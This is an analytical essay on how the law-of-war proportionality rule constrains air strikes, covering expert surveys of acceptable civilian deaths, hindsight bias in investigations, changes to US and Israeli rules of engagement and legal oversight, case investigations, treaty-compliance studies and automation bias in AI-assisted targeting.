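Suppose A's staff expect the strike on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, and two officers have to advise on it. One has a limit of 30 deaths and the other a limit of 200. These are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the officers' answers.

The first officer might reason that a general staff has deputies and a reserve command post, so B would probably be giving orders again within days. The treaty counts only a "concrete and direct" advantage, and this officer might think a few days of confusion justify some civilian deaths but not 100. The second might reason that B's army is deep inside A, people are dying every day, and confusion among B's commanders could stop the advance, so 100 deaths would be terrible but not excessive.

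The two officers disagree about what the strike will achieve, which nobody can know in advance, and about how much that is worth, but neither has misread the rule or ignored a fact. The first would have to call the attack unlawful, while the second could approve it even if more deaths were expected. At least a quarter of the officers who gave a number would have agreed with the first, and at least a quarter with the second. The academics differed even more. A quarter would have accepted at most 50 deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more.

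How much the experts agree depends on how many people the strike would kill. If the staff expected 30 deaths, at least three quarters of the experts in each group who gave a number would have allowed it. Asking experts for the maximum number of deaths they would accept exposes disagreement that a commander with an easier case might never notice.

Most of the academics and more than half of the officers did not give a number. Some had rejected the target or chosen an extreme answer, and others may have thought the question had no sensible answer with so little information. A real commander would know much more about the headquarters and could discuss it with a lawyer and the staff, which might bring the answers closer together. But everyone in the experiment was given the same facts, so the officers' disagreement did not come from having different information.

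The experiment is also the closest thing to a survey of how many civilian deaths officers would accept for a military gain. It is limited evidence of that because the officers judged what was permissible rather than what they would do themselves, and the sample was not limited to officers who approve strikes.

### What the differences depend on

Experience did not explain the disagreement. Officers with and without combat experience gave broadly similar answers, as did lawyers and philosophers. Nationality mattered more, with American academics and officers permitting more deaths than the others and agreeing less among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israelis. This wider spread may be partly because people are less sensitive to differences between large numbers, so the difference between 500 and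 600 deaths feels smaller than the difference between 10 and 110.

The Israel Democracy Institute presented the lower Israeli numbers as the most interesting finding. It quoted Daniel Statman, one of the researchers, as saying that Israeli officers were far less tolerant of civilian deaths than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the study were American. All the officers answered questions about an invented war, years before the war in Gaza began in 2023, so their answers are weak evidence of what Israeli officers have approved since.

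Political views may matter too. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge targeted killings of suspected terrorists. The experts responded to the facts of each case, but their conclusions also correlated with their ideology. This was true whether they only weighed benefit against harm or also considered whether the killing would achieve its aim and whether there was a less harmful way. The researchers found no sign of bias in how the experts processed the facts, so the experts seem to have understood the cases well enough but cared about different things.

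### Judging a decision after people have died

Courts and investigators who apply the reasonable commander standard are also supposed to set aside their knowledge of how the attack ended. Psychologists have long suspected that people find this difficult. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. The students rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well.

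Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether the same thing happens with military decisions. One of their three cases resembled an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. The Taliban had stolen two fuel trucks from NATO forces and got them stuck on a river bank. Local people came to collect the fuel, and an American jet bombed the trucks at the request of German forces. As many as 142 people died, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers who called in the strike, finding that they had not known civilians were there.

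*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes an experiment with four groups: Israeli students with combat experience, Israeli students without it, students in Melbourne and Australian officers. Everyone received the same facts about an attack, except that some read that civilians had died and others that none had. All four groups showed some bias. People tended to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if they had not. The Israeli students with combat experience showed the least bias, and the Australian officers also showed comparatively little.

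Broude and Levy cautiously conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to the bias than legal experts. Three of the four groups were students, so the study is weaker evidence about judges and prosecutors. Lipshitz and Barak's experiment with Israeli officers, *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, also gives less reason for confidence in experience. The outcome of a military decision changed how the officers rated it, and failure affected their ratings more than success did.

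Some use of hindsight may be reasonable. The deaths of 40 people in a yard, for example, are a reason to ask whether the drone crew could have seen them. But everyone in the experiment had the same description of what the commander knew, so the deaths should have made little difference to their judgments.

The bias can be unfair to a careful but unlucky commander, and it can also protect a reckless one, which probably matters more for civilians. If a commander bombs a usually crowded building without checking it and everyone happens to be out, investigators may see no reason to investigate. Inbar Levy, one of the researchers, points out that people behave more cautiously when they expect others to judge them in hindsight. Levy calls this a possible drawback because a commander may avoid a risky attack that the law allows, though people living next to the target might welcome that caution.

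### Does the disagreement matter?

The committee of 2000 did not expect experts to agree in close cases. Statman and colleagues accept that experts can recognise extreme cases, and think the drafters of the treaty may have had only these in mind when they wrote "excessive". The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court makes an attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. Even if proportionality ruled out only extreme cases, it would forbid flattening a full apartment block to kill one ordinary soldier.

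Statman and colleagues reply that most attacks fall between the extremes. That probably overstates it, since staff in many air campaigns expect most strikes to kill no civilians. But strikes on important targets in cities may cause a large share of civilian deaths, and the experts disagreed about these attacks.

Experts agree more about distinction, which concerns whether a target is military, than about proportionality. More than nine in ten officers and about nine in ten academics called each target legitimate, but the targets were a general headquarters and a working air base, which are about as clearly military as targets get. The facts about civilian buildings and people are often doubtful, and Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, notes that the law sets no fixed level of certainty for judging a target military. States also disagree about whether an attacker may bomb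 businesses that fund the enemy's war, as the American argument about cocaine boats shows.

Disagreement can continue after an investigation. In June 2018 Israeli fire killed Razan Al-Najjar, a 21-year-old Palestinian paramedic, during demonstrations at the Gaza border. Krebs (2020) describes in *Law Wars* how Israeli and international investigations reached opposite legal conclusions and new information led to more disputes, including over which rules applied.

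Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor, thinks it was a mistake to look for a number. In a response printed with the Hebrew report, he argues that proportionality protects civilians mainly through duties that a commander can carry out. The commander has to gather information about the people near the target, plan the attack to spare them, warn them where possible, and look into any deaths afterwards. Cohen adds that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone over proportionality, the attacker had also failed to take precautions, so none of the convictions rested on the number of deaths alone.

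This is the best of the replies, because a court can check whether somebody looked at the yard before the strike. But it means the rule settles less than it seemed to, since both officers advising on the headquarters could carry out every one of Cohen's duties and still disagree about whether the law permits killing 100 people.

Practice might bring commanders closer together. Schmitt's article came out of a workshop at the US Naval War College, where experienced military lawyers from four countries and academic specialists discussed eight invented situations. They reached a broad consensus on most points, possibly because discussion narrowed their differences or because some participants were too polite to voice theirs. The organisers had also chosen the participants carefully, and the published analysis gives Schmitt's sense of the group's view, though individual members sometimes disagreed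 with it.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, another of the Israeli respondents, suggests holding mock trials, since real judgments are too rare to guide anyone. He also suggests that commanders imagine an enemy making the same attack on their own side. Israel's military headquarters is in central Tel Aviv, so an Israeli officer could ask how many people in the surrounding streets an enemy could lawfully kill to destroy it. The exercise would make it harder to undervalue foreign lives, though two officers could still reach different numbers.

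Practice may not be enough to make officers agree. The American officers agreed with one another less than any other group did, although their army had been at war for well over a decade and had plenty of lawyers. An army can make its officers more consistent by setting a limit on civilian casualties, but that limit is a policy its leaders choose and can change.

### Relying on the commander's character

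In the Hebrew report, the researchers thought a state might follow a rule of holding fire in doubtful cases during lesser conflicts, but not when its existence was at stake. Governments at war readily claim that their state's existence is at stake. The researchers also concluded that courts would rarely be justified in convicting a soldier for breaking the proportionality rule, because in most cases experts could not reliably say that the soldier had broken it.

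Three of them (De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) later argued in *In Bello Proportionality* that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. They suggest looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by asking what a person of good character would do. For the headquarters strike, this would mean asking whether the commander took the neighbours' lives seriously and was honest about what the strike could achieve, rather than whether 100 deaths was above some correct limit.

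This view has some merit. Armies can train character to some extent, as the ethics sessions in Iraq suggest, and a commander who cares about the people near a target will probably look harder for a way to spare them. The view may also accurately describe what happens when a decent person has to apply a vague rule.

But a standard of good character depends on the commander's good intentions. It does nothing to restrain a commander who despises the enemy population, the very person legal process was supposed to restrain. Such a commander could approve the strike on the headquarters and afterwards find respectable experts who would have permitted several hundred deaths. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the decision came from contempt, because a conscientious officer might have made the same one.

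## Does the legal process around an attack hold the decision-maker to the law?

If the legal process works, nobody has to trust the commander's character. But the people who write the rules, employ the lawyers and run the investigations mostly work for the government that is fighting the war.

### Who sets the rules before an attack

In the United States, the president and the defence secretary approve the rules of engagement. Lower-level commanders may add restrictions but need permission to loosen them. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, and a government can drop the extra restrictions immediately without breaking any treaty.

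Different rules can lead to different decisions about the same target. Australian fighter pilots in the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 flew under Australian rules. The Sun-Herald, a Sydney newspaper, reported a year later that the 14 pilots had called off about 40 bombing runs between them because what they saw at the target did not match the intelligence from their briefing.

Armed forces call the estimate of harm to civilians a collateral damage estimate, and they follow a standard method to make it. In the American version, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, analysts work through up to five levels. They first check whether the weapon's effects could reach any civilian building, and if not, they stop. At the next levels they adjust the weapon, the fuse and the angle of attack to reduce harm. They estimate how many people will die only at the fifth level.

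The method leaves out bombs that miss, passers-by, and secondary explosions, which analysts cannot reliably predict. In a strike on a warehouse full of rockets, secondary explosions could do more harm than all the effects the analysts counted.

The results have sometimes been poor. For a 2017 investigation in the New York Times Magazine, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five strikes by the American-led coalition had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157.

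A defence secretary or a senior commander can set and change the civilian casualty limit. A strike can be disproportionate below the limit or lawful above it. In 2003, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians in Iraq. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved all of them, the New York Times reported that July. The limit may still have discouraged officers from proposing others.

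Later American limits were lower. In the campaign against Islamic State, commanders could at first approve very few strikes that put civilians at risk. USA Today reported in 2016 that the Pentagon had since allowed them to accept up to ten expected civilian deaths in some areas.

### Israel's limits after 7 October 2023

Israel raised its limits much further within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers could usually approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, though sometimes they could accept up to five. The new order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike on a wide range of military targets, according to Reuters' summary of the findings, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. On a few occasions, senior commanders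 approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

A second order, issued late on 8 October, allowed strikes that would together risk up to 500 civilian lives a day. The army lifted that cap two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they considered lawful, according to Ynetnews. Israeli military sources said the cap had been a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who wrote up the Naval War College workshop, thought mid-level officers might have read the cap as a quota.

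According to Country News, the army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had used lawful methods throughout. It called the war unprecedented, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. In November 2023 the army halved the limit for low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, but the rules remained much looser than before the war.

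Suppose that, under such rules, a strike on a warehouse holding rockets is expected to kill six neighbours. On 6 October the decision would have gone to a more senior commander. Two days later, a mid-ranking officer could have approved the strike with the same analysis and legal advice. Everyone would have followed the procedure on both days, and the legal test would have been the same, although an officer could argue that destroying the rockets had become more valuable.

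The army also relaxed the steps meant to give decision-makers accurate information. It relied on contested methods of assessing the risk to civilians and struck with less intelligence than in earlier wars, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. One method estimated how many people were left in a building from mobile phone use in the wider neighbourhood, without anyone watching the building. A limit of 20 civilian deaths would not stop a strike on a building holding 40 people if the staff expected only five to die.

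*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the London-based monitoring group Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Strikes that killed civilians together with relatives killed an average of at least 15 family members, more than in any other conflict Airwars had documented. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the new limits. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into one of the most crowded places on earth in the first seven weeks, so deaths would have been very high under the old limits too, if the army could have fought at that pace under them.

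Perhaps so many lawyers and officers would not have accepted a plainly illegal limit, but the experts in the headquarters experiment disagreed so widely that many of them would have found a limit of 20 acceptable for an important target. That limit is much harder to defend for a low-ranking fighter.

Policy can also become stricter, and there is good evidence that this saves lives. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO-led forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses where civilians might be. The United Nations counted 359 civilian deaths from air strikes that year and 171 the next, even though the number of foreign troops had risen sharply. McChrystal's reason was partly practical, based on what he called "insurgent math", in which each innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies.

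### Can a legal adviser stop a strike?

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. In most armies the adviser cannot veto an attack. A commander can order a strike after being told it is probably unlawful, although the advice may then become evidence in an investigation. Israel is formally an exception, because the army treats its chief lawyer's rulings on legal questions as binding. But those rulings don't establish who is inside a building, and Israel loosened its limits under this system.

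Legal advisers do sometimes stop attacks. In October 2001, Seymour Hersh reported in the New Yorker that an American drone had followed a convoy thought to be carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, to a building in Afghanistan. General Tommy Franks, who was running the war, held fire because his legal adviser objected. Hersh relied on anonymous officials, and accounts of that night differ.

For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), the American law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She describes lawyers who persuaded commanders to change their plans, often in informal conversations long before a final approval. She found that lawyers had more influence when they worked closely with the unit but answered to senior lawyers outside it, so that the commander did not control their careers. The lawyers were describing their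 own work, so they may have overstated how much commanders listened. But an army can provide or remove several of the features she identified, such as a separate chain of command.

Craig Jones, a geographer who interviewed American, British and Israeli military lawyers for *The War Lawyers* (2020), is less flattering. The lawyers he met restrained some attacks, but they also saw their job as helping commanders achieve their aims, and often suggested a different weapon or time that would make a strike lawful. Such changes can still save lives, but the advice behind them leaves no trace if the strike kills no one living nearby and ends no one's career.

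No army seems to publish how many strikes its lawyers have stopped or changed, so the public doesn't know how often this happens. It probably also depends on the commander, and commanders who most need a lawyer's objection are the most likely to ignore it. Senior officials reportedly did so when Southern Command's lawyer questioned the boat strikes.

### The removal of senior American lawyers

On 21 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. Some reports count three removals, but the Navy's top lawyer had already left, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, and the officer temporarily doing the job stayed on, according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who "give sound constitutional advice" and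 did not exist to be "roadblocks".

The law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice. Senator Mazie Hirono and colleagues wrote to Hegseth that the removals appeared to directly violate this law. That is debatable, because the statute protects the advice without guaranteeing that the lawyers keep their posts. But a successor who has seen two predecessors removed as "roadblocks" may well object less often.

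None of these officers advised on individual strikes. The top lawyer of each service deals mainly with matters such as personnel, training and discipline, while other lawyers advise the commanders who run operations. Their removal would therefore affect a planned air strike indirectly, through what lawyers learn and what they think will happen to them if they say no. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that even before the removals, institutional obstacles kept lawyers in tactical units from guarding against misuse of the military.

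Hegseth ordered a broader review in March 2026. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026) tells the services to divide legal work between uniformed lawyers and civilian general counsels. The services had 45 days for the assessment and six months to make the changes, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Hegseth complained that legal offices had "grown bloated" and kept military lawyers from their main job of advising commanders in the field. An insider who spoke to Defense One (2026) suspected that another purpose was to move legal decisions to general counsels because they are more responsive to political appointees. In May, Hegseth set up a panel to examine the whole military legal system.

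His stated aim is reasonable, since more lawyers beside commanders could properly check more strikes. But *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that the government was also using roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special federal prosecutors, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of advice in the field. An earlier report, quoted by Lawfare, said the overhaul aimed to retrain lawyers to give "more expansive legal advice" so that commanders could use more aggressive tactics. If that is right, strikes could still go through legal review, but lawyers could approve some they would previously have rejected.

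### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon also had a programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, whose staff looked for mistakes that a legal review tends to miss. It began in 2022, after an American drone killed an aid worker and his family in Kabul. The staff mapped where civilians lived and worked, checked lists of off-limits places, and looked into reports of deaths. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against planned strikes.

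The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff from just under 200 people to about two dozen before the war with Iran began in February 2026, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 16 of these staff and said it needed at least nine, but was left with one. An earlier count in ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) put the command's number at ten before the cuts, and the article adds that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. At the programme's central office near the Pentagon, staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. Two officials said in Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that the remaining staff could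 not investigate major incidents, including the strike on the school in Minab.

Officials gave several reasons. The Army's leadership called the programme redundant. Critics argued that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. The Pentagon said it was moving the work into the regional commands, according to We Got This Covered's *What do you know, it was Hegseth’s fears of wokeness*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with what happened at Central Command. Current and former officials said Hegseth considered the programme "woke", and he later told a gathering of generals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

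Hegseth had asked the major commands in early 2025 for their views on cutting the civilian protection programme. Nine chose the mildest of three options, a cut of 65 per cent, while two rejected every option and asked to keep the full programme. WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), an interview with one of the reporters who saw the results, incorrectly describes all the commanders as rejecting the cuts. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The commanders had no obvious reason to want more oversight, but they said it made their strikes more accurate. Their responses are some of the best recent evidence that senior officers want help in sparing civilians, even if their reasons were partly military.

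The DoD Inspector General (2026), which began examining the programme at the end of 2024, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress then stopped or went backwards, although Hegseth had announced no formal decision. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm. Some of the problems began earlier, as the committee had taken until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which tasks.

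The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires it to have. Just Security interprets the report as showing an actual violation. The Joint Staff replied that the commands still met their legal duties, and the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying. But in April 2026 Colby had proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and at the end of August the Pentagon was still considering the proposal.

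The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, excluding the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Most died in two strikes in Yemen that spring. The timing fits the critics' account, but the U.S. government was also bombing far more often, and no published investigation has linked either strike to the absence of an adviser.

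Admiral Frank Bradley's record suggests that the institution around a commander can matter as much as the commander. When he led Joint Special Operations Command, he ordered reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and used the findings to change how his forces worked. Wes Bryant, a former official in the programme who worked with Bradley's staff, told ProPublica, "We viewed Bradley as a model." Months after the programme collapsed, Bradley directed the follow-up strike on the boat survivors in the Caribbean.

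### When is a bad strike a crime?

After an attack, a legal process can still hold the commander to account. But the rules that bind an army cover much more than the crimes for which a court can punish an individual.

A prosecutor has to prove what the accused knew or intended. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that a person commits a war crime by attacking protected people on purpose, or by attacking while knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, is enough. The judges in the Galić case accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians, but the treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The law of war also requires attackers to take precautions,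 but no international rule makes it a crime merely to fail to take them.

The displaced family in the warehouse shows how much difference this makes.

| What the commander knew | Likely position in law |
|---|---|
| Had a convincing file and had made every feasible check | No breach |
| Could easily have sent a drone to look, but did not think of it | Breach of the duty to take precautions, but probably no war crime |
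| Suspected that a family had moved in and chose not to look | A war crime under some courts' reading, but not others' |
| Knew that the rockets had gone and the family was there | War crime |

In the second case, the state may be responsible under international law and might owe compensation, even though no individual is guilty of a crime. Few families get a court to hear such a claim.

This gap is partly deliberate. Soldiers make decisions quickly with bad information, and if every careless mistake could lead to a murder trial, armies might hide their mistakes even more than they do now. But the gap also gives commanders less legal reason to look for bad news. National law can fill some of it. An American court martial, for example, can try an officer for dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, neither of which requires intent, so when the United States charges nobody after a careless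 strike, that is partly a choice.

Commanders can also be guilty because of crimes their troops committed. To convict a commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court must find that the commander had effective control over the troops, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In 1945, an American military commission used an early and very harsh version of the doctrine to sentence General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although he had lost contact with many of those troops.

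Command responsibility is harder to prove under modern law. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders and rapes by his men in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do about troops in another country.

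Command responsibility rarely helps hold a commander accountable for an air strike that hits the wrong building. It makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, and if everyone from the analyst to the pilot made an honest mistake, there was no crime. A commander who personally orders an attack is directly responsible for that order, and the prosecutor then has to prove what the commander knew.

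### Four investigations

The results of well-known investigations vary a good deal, and hardly any of them led to a trial.

| Case | Deaths | Main finding | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | 42 | Human and technical errors, including breaches of the law of war, but no intent | 16 people disciplined, none charged |
| American drone strike in Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Errors, but no breach of the law | Nobody disciplined |
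| Killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan, inquiry published in 2020 | 39 | Credible information that 25 soldiers took part in unlawful killings | One former soldier charged in the next five years |
| Israeli drone strike on World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza, 2024 | 7 | Mistaken identification and breaches of army procedure | Two officers dismissed, three reprimanded |

In Kunduz, an American gunship was supposed to support Afghan troops by attacking a building that the Taliban had taken. The crew had left in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites, and their equipment first pointed them to an empty field. They then picked a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. It was a hospital run by the charity Doctors Without Borders. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list but did not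 notice the hospital on it.

The general who announced the results said that investigators did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with punishments ranging from counselling to removal from command. The United States apologised and offered $6,000 to each family of the dead. Doctors Without Borders wanted an independent international inquiry but never got one.

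In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, American drone crews followed a car through Kabul for about eight hours and mistook its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for a terrorist. He worked for an American aid group, and the containers he was loading probably held water. A drone strike killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The Air Force's inspector general then blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin apologised, but accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

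These two cases became famous because someone outside the army could prove who had died. In 2021 the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. Many of the strikes were probably lawful, but probably not all of them. Bryant told ProPublica that every command's first reaction is "No, we didn't kill civilians".

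The Australian case is different because it concerned deliberate killings, not mistakes. The inquiry, led by the judge Paul Brereton, found credible information that soldiers had murdered prisoners and farmers, and that none of the killings could be explained by the heat of battle. Some patrol commanders had told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. Experts agree that the law forbids this, so the legal process ought to work here if it works anywhere.

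Yet by November 2025, five years after the inquiry published its report, prosecutors had charged only one man, Oliver Schulz, with murder. They could not use what soldiers had been forced to tell the inquiry, and many witnesses lived under Taliban rule. The inquiry found no evidence that officers above the patrols had known of the killings, which ruled out most cases based on command responsibility. In 2024 the government instead took medals away from some of those officers. Still, Australia did more than most countries at war have done. The investigation happened only because Australian soldiers eventually talked, and the government published findings that disgraced its most admired troops.

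In the Israeli strike on World Central Kitchen, a drone hit three cars one after another as survivors moved between them. The army said its officers had mistaken the aid workers for Hamas gunmen and had broken its procedures. The army dismissed two of the officers within four days, a far faster response than in any of the other cases. Six of the seven victims were foreigners, and several allied governments were demanding an explanation.

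Other Israeli investigations have moved more slowly. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, looked at 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the army had said it was investigating, or would investigate, harm to civilians or other wrongdoing in Gaza and the West Bank. One led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees, and five others ended with a finding of violations. The army closed seven without finding fault and had reported no outcome for the other 39. Some were recent, and the army says it is still examining many incidents, so the share that ends in punishment may rise. The group could count only cases that had become public.

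The International Criminal Court can step in when a country does not genuinely investigate. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly over their alleged responsibility as superiors for attacks on civilians. Israel rejects the charges and the court's jurisdiction. The court has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest people. The United States has imposed sanctions on several of its judges.

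Political leaders can also undo a punishment after the legal process has worked well. In 2012, Clint Lorance, an American lieutenant, ordered his men to fire on three Afghans on a motorcycle, and they killed two. Soldiers from his own platoon testified against him, and a court martial sentenced him to 20 years in prison for murder, which a general later reduced to 19. President Trump pardoned him in 2019, after Lorance had served six years.

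### Do treaties restrain armies?

Individual cases cannot show how much the law restrains armies overall, because nobody knows what those armies would have done without it. Two studies compared many wars to address this question.

In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They tested whether states that had joined the treaties then in force to protect civilians intentionally killed fewer enemy civilians than states that had not. They found no evidence of this, including among democracies and in wars where both sides had joined.

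Strategy was a better predictor. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, when fighting guerrillas, and when they wanted to conquer territory. Valentino and colleagues argue that leaders attack civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. If so, most of these deaths came from policies their leaders chose, and an officer who insisted on the law would have been opposing the government's plan for winning the war.

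James Morrow reached a more hopeful result in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He also studied twentieth-century wars between states, but covered nine subjects, including prisoners of war, chemical weapons, bombing and the treatment of civilians. He rated each side's compliance with the rules on each subject on a four-level scale, then examined which factors were associated with better compliance.

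Morrow found that compliance depended mainly on reciprocity. Each side's conduct tended to match the other's, more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. A treaty may help by making clear what counts as a violation, so each side knows what will provoke the other. Morrow also found that democracies followed the rules better after ratifying them, while ratification made no clear difference to how other governments behaved. Compliance was best on chemical weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians.

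The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues looked only at the deliberate killing of civilians, which is where Morrow found the law weakest. Chemical weapons are easy to recognise, leaders control them tightly, and the enemy can retaliate with the same weapons. A soldier may shoot a farmer without his government knowing, and the enemy may never hear of it. The studies still disagree about democracies, probably in part because they measured different things.

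Neither study can fully separate the effect of a treaty from differences between the states that join and those that don't. Governments are more willing to ratify a treaty they already mean to obey, which would make treaties look more effective than they are. Nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer distinguishes careful armies from brutal ones. The studies also provide little evidence about legal advisers or courts martial, since a state can ratify a treaty and never punish anyone for breaking it.

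Reciprocity is a poor safeguard for civilians in many current wars. It works when each side can hurt the other in the same way, so it gives an air force little reason to spare people whose own side has no aircraft. It can also lead each side to treat the other's atrocities as permission to commit its own. Additional Protocol I therefore forbids reprisals against civilians, whatever the enemy has done. Several states, including Britain, reserved a right to depart from that rule when they joined.

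## Does a human still decide when software recommends the target?

Good intentions and legal process both depend on someone considering the attack before approving it. If an officer approves whatever a program proposes, it hardly matters whether that officer is merciful or has a lawyer available. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the worry that approval could become "a mere formality".

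Suppose a program, instead of a team of analysts, connects the telephone call, the lorries and the warehouse. The commander then sees the warehouse as one of fifty buildings on a screen, with a score of 92 per cent beside it. The commander receives targets faster than before, and perhaps nobody in the room can explain the score.

### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can lead an officer to act wrongly, for example by approving a strike on a clinic that the software has labelled a barracks. It can also lead an officer to fail to act, for example by not checking a yard because no alert has appeared.

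Trusting the software isn't necessarily lazy. Someone who has seen it get 200 targets right has good reason to expect it to get the next one right, and checking takes effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So although better software makes fewer mistakes, people may be less likely to catch them.

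Time pressure makes checking harder. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human check is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one have to judge whether it is the threat from its route, its timing and the way it moves. Santoro reasons that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model, which will not be tired or frightened. He proposes that people decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians, and then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

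Santoro's argument assumes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". That fairly describes someone at a console with one screen and a few seconds, but it fits a commander less well if they can send a drone to look at the warehouse again or ask someone who knows the town. Such a commander can catch mistakes that the software cannot, but checking takes time.

The number of targets matters too. The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to have computers analyse drone video. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army unit of 20 people using the system performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the admiral who then ran the agency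 in charge of much of Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Twenty people sharing those decisions equally would have 72 seconds for each. Many of the decisions presumably dismiss a target rather than approve a strike, but 72 seconds is not long enough to look at a building properly.

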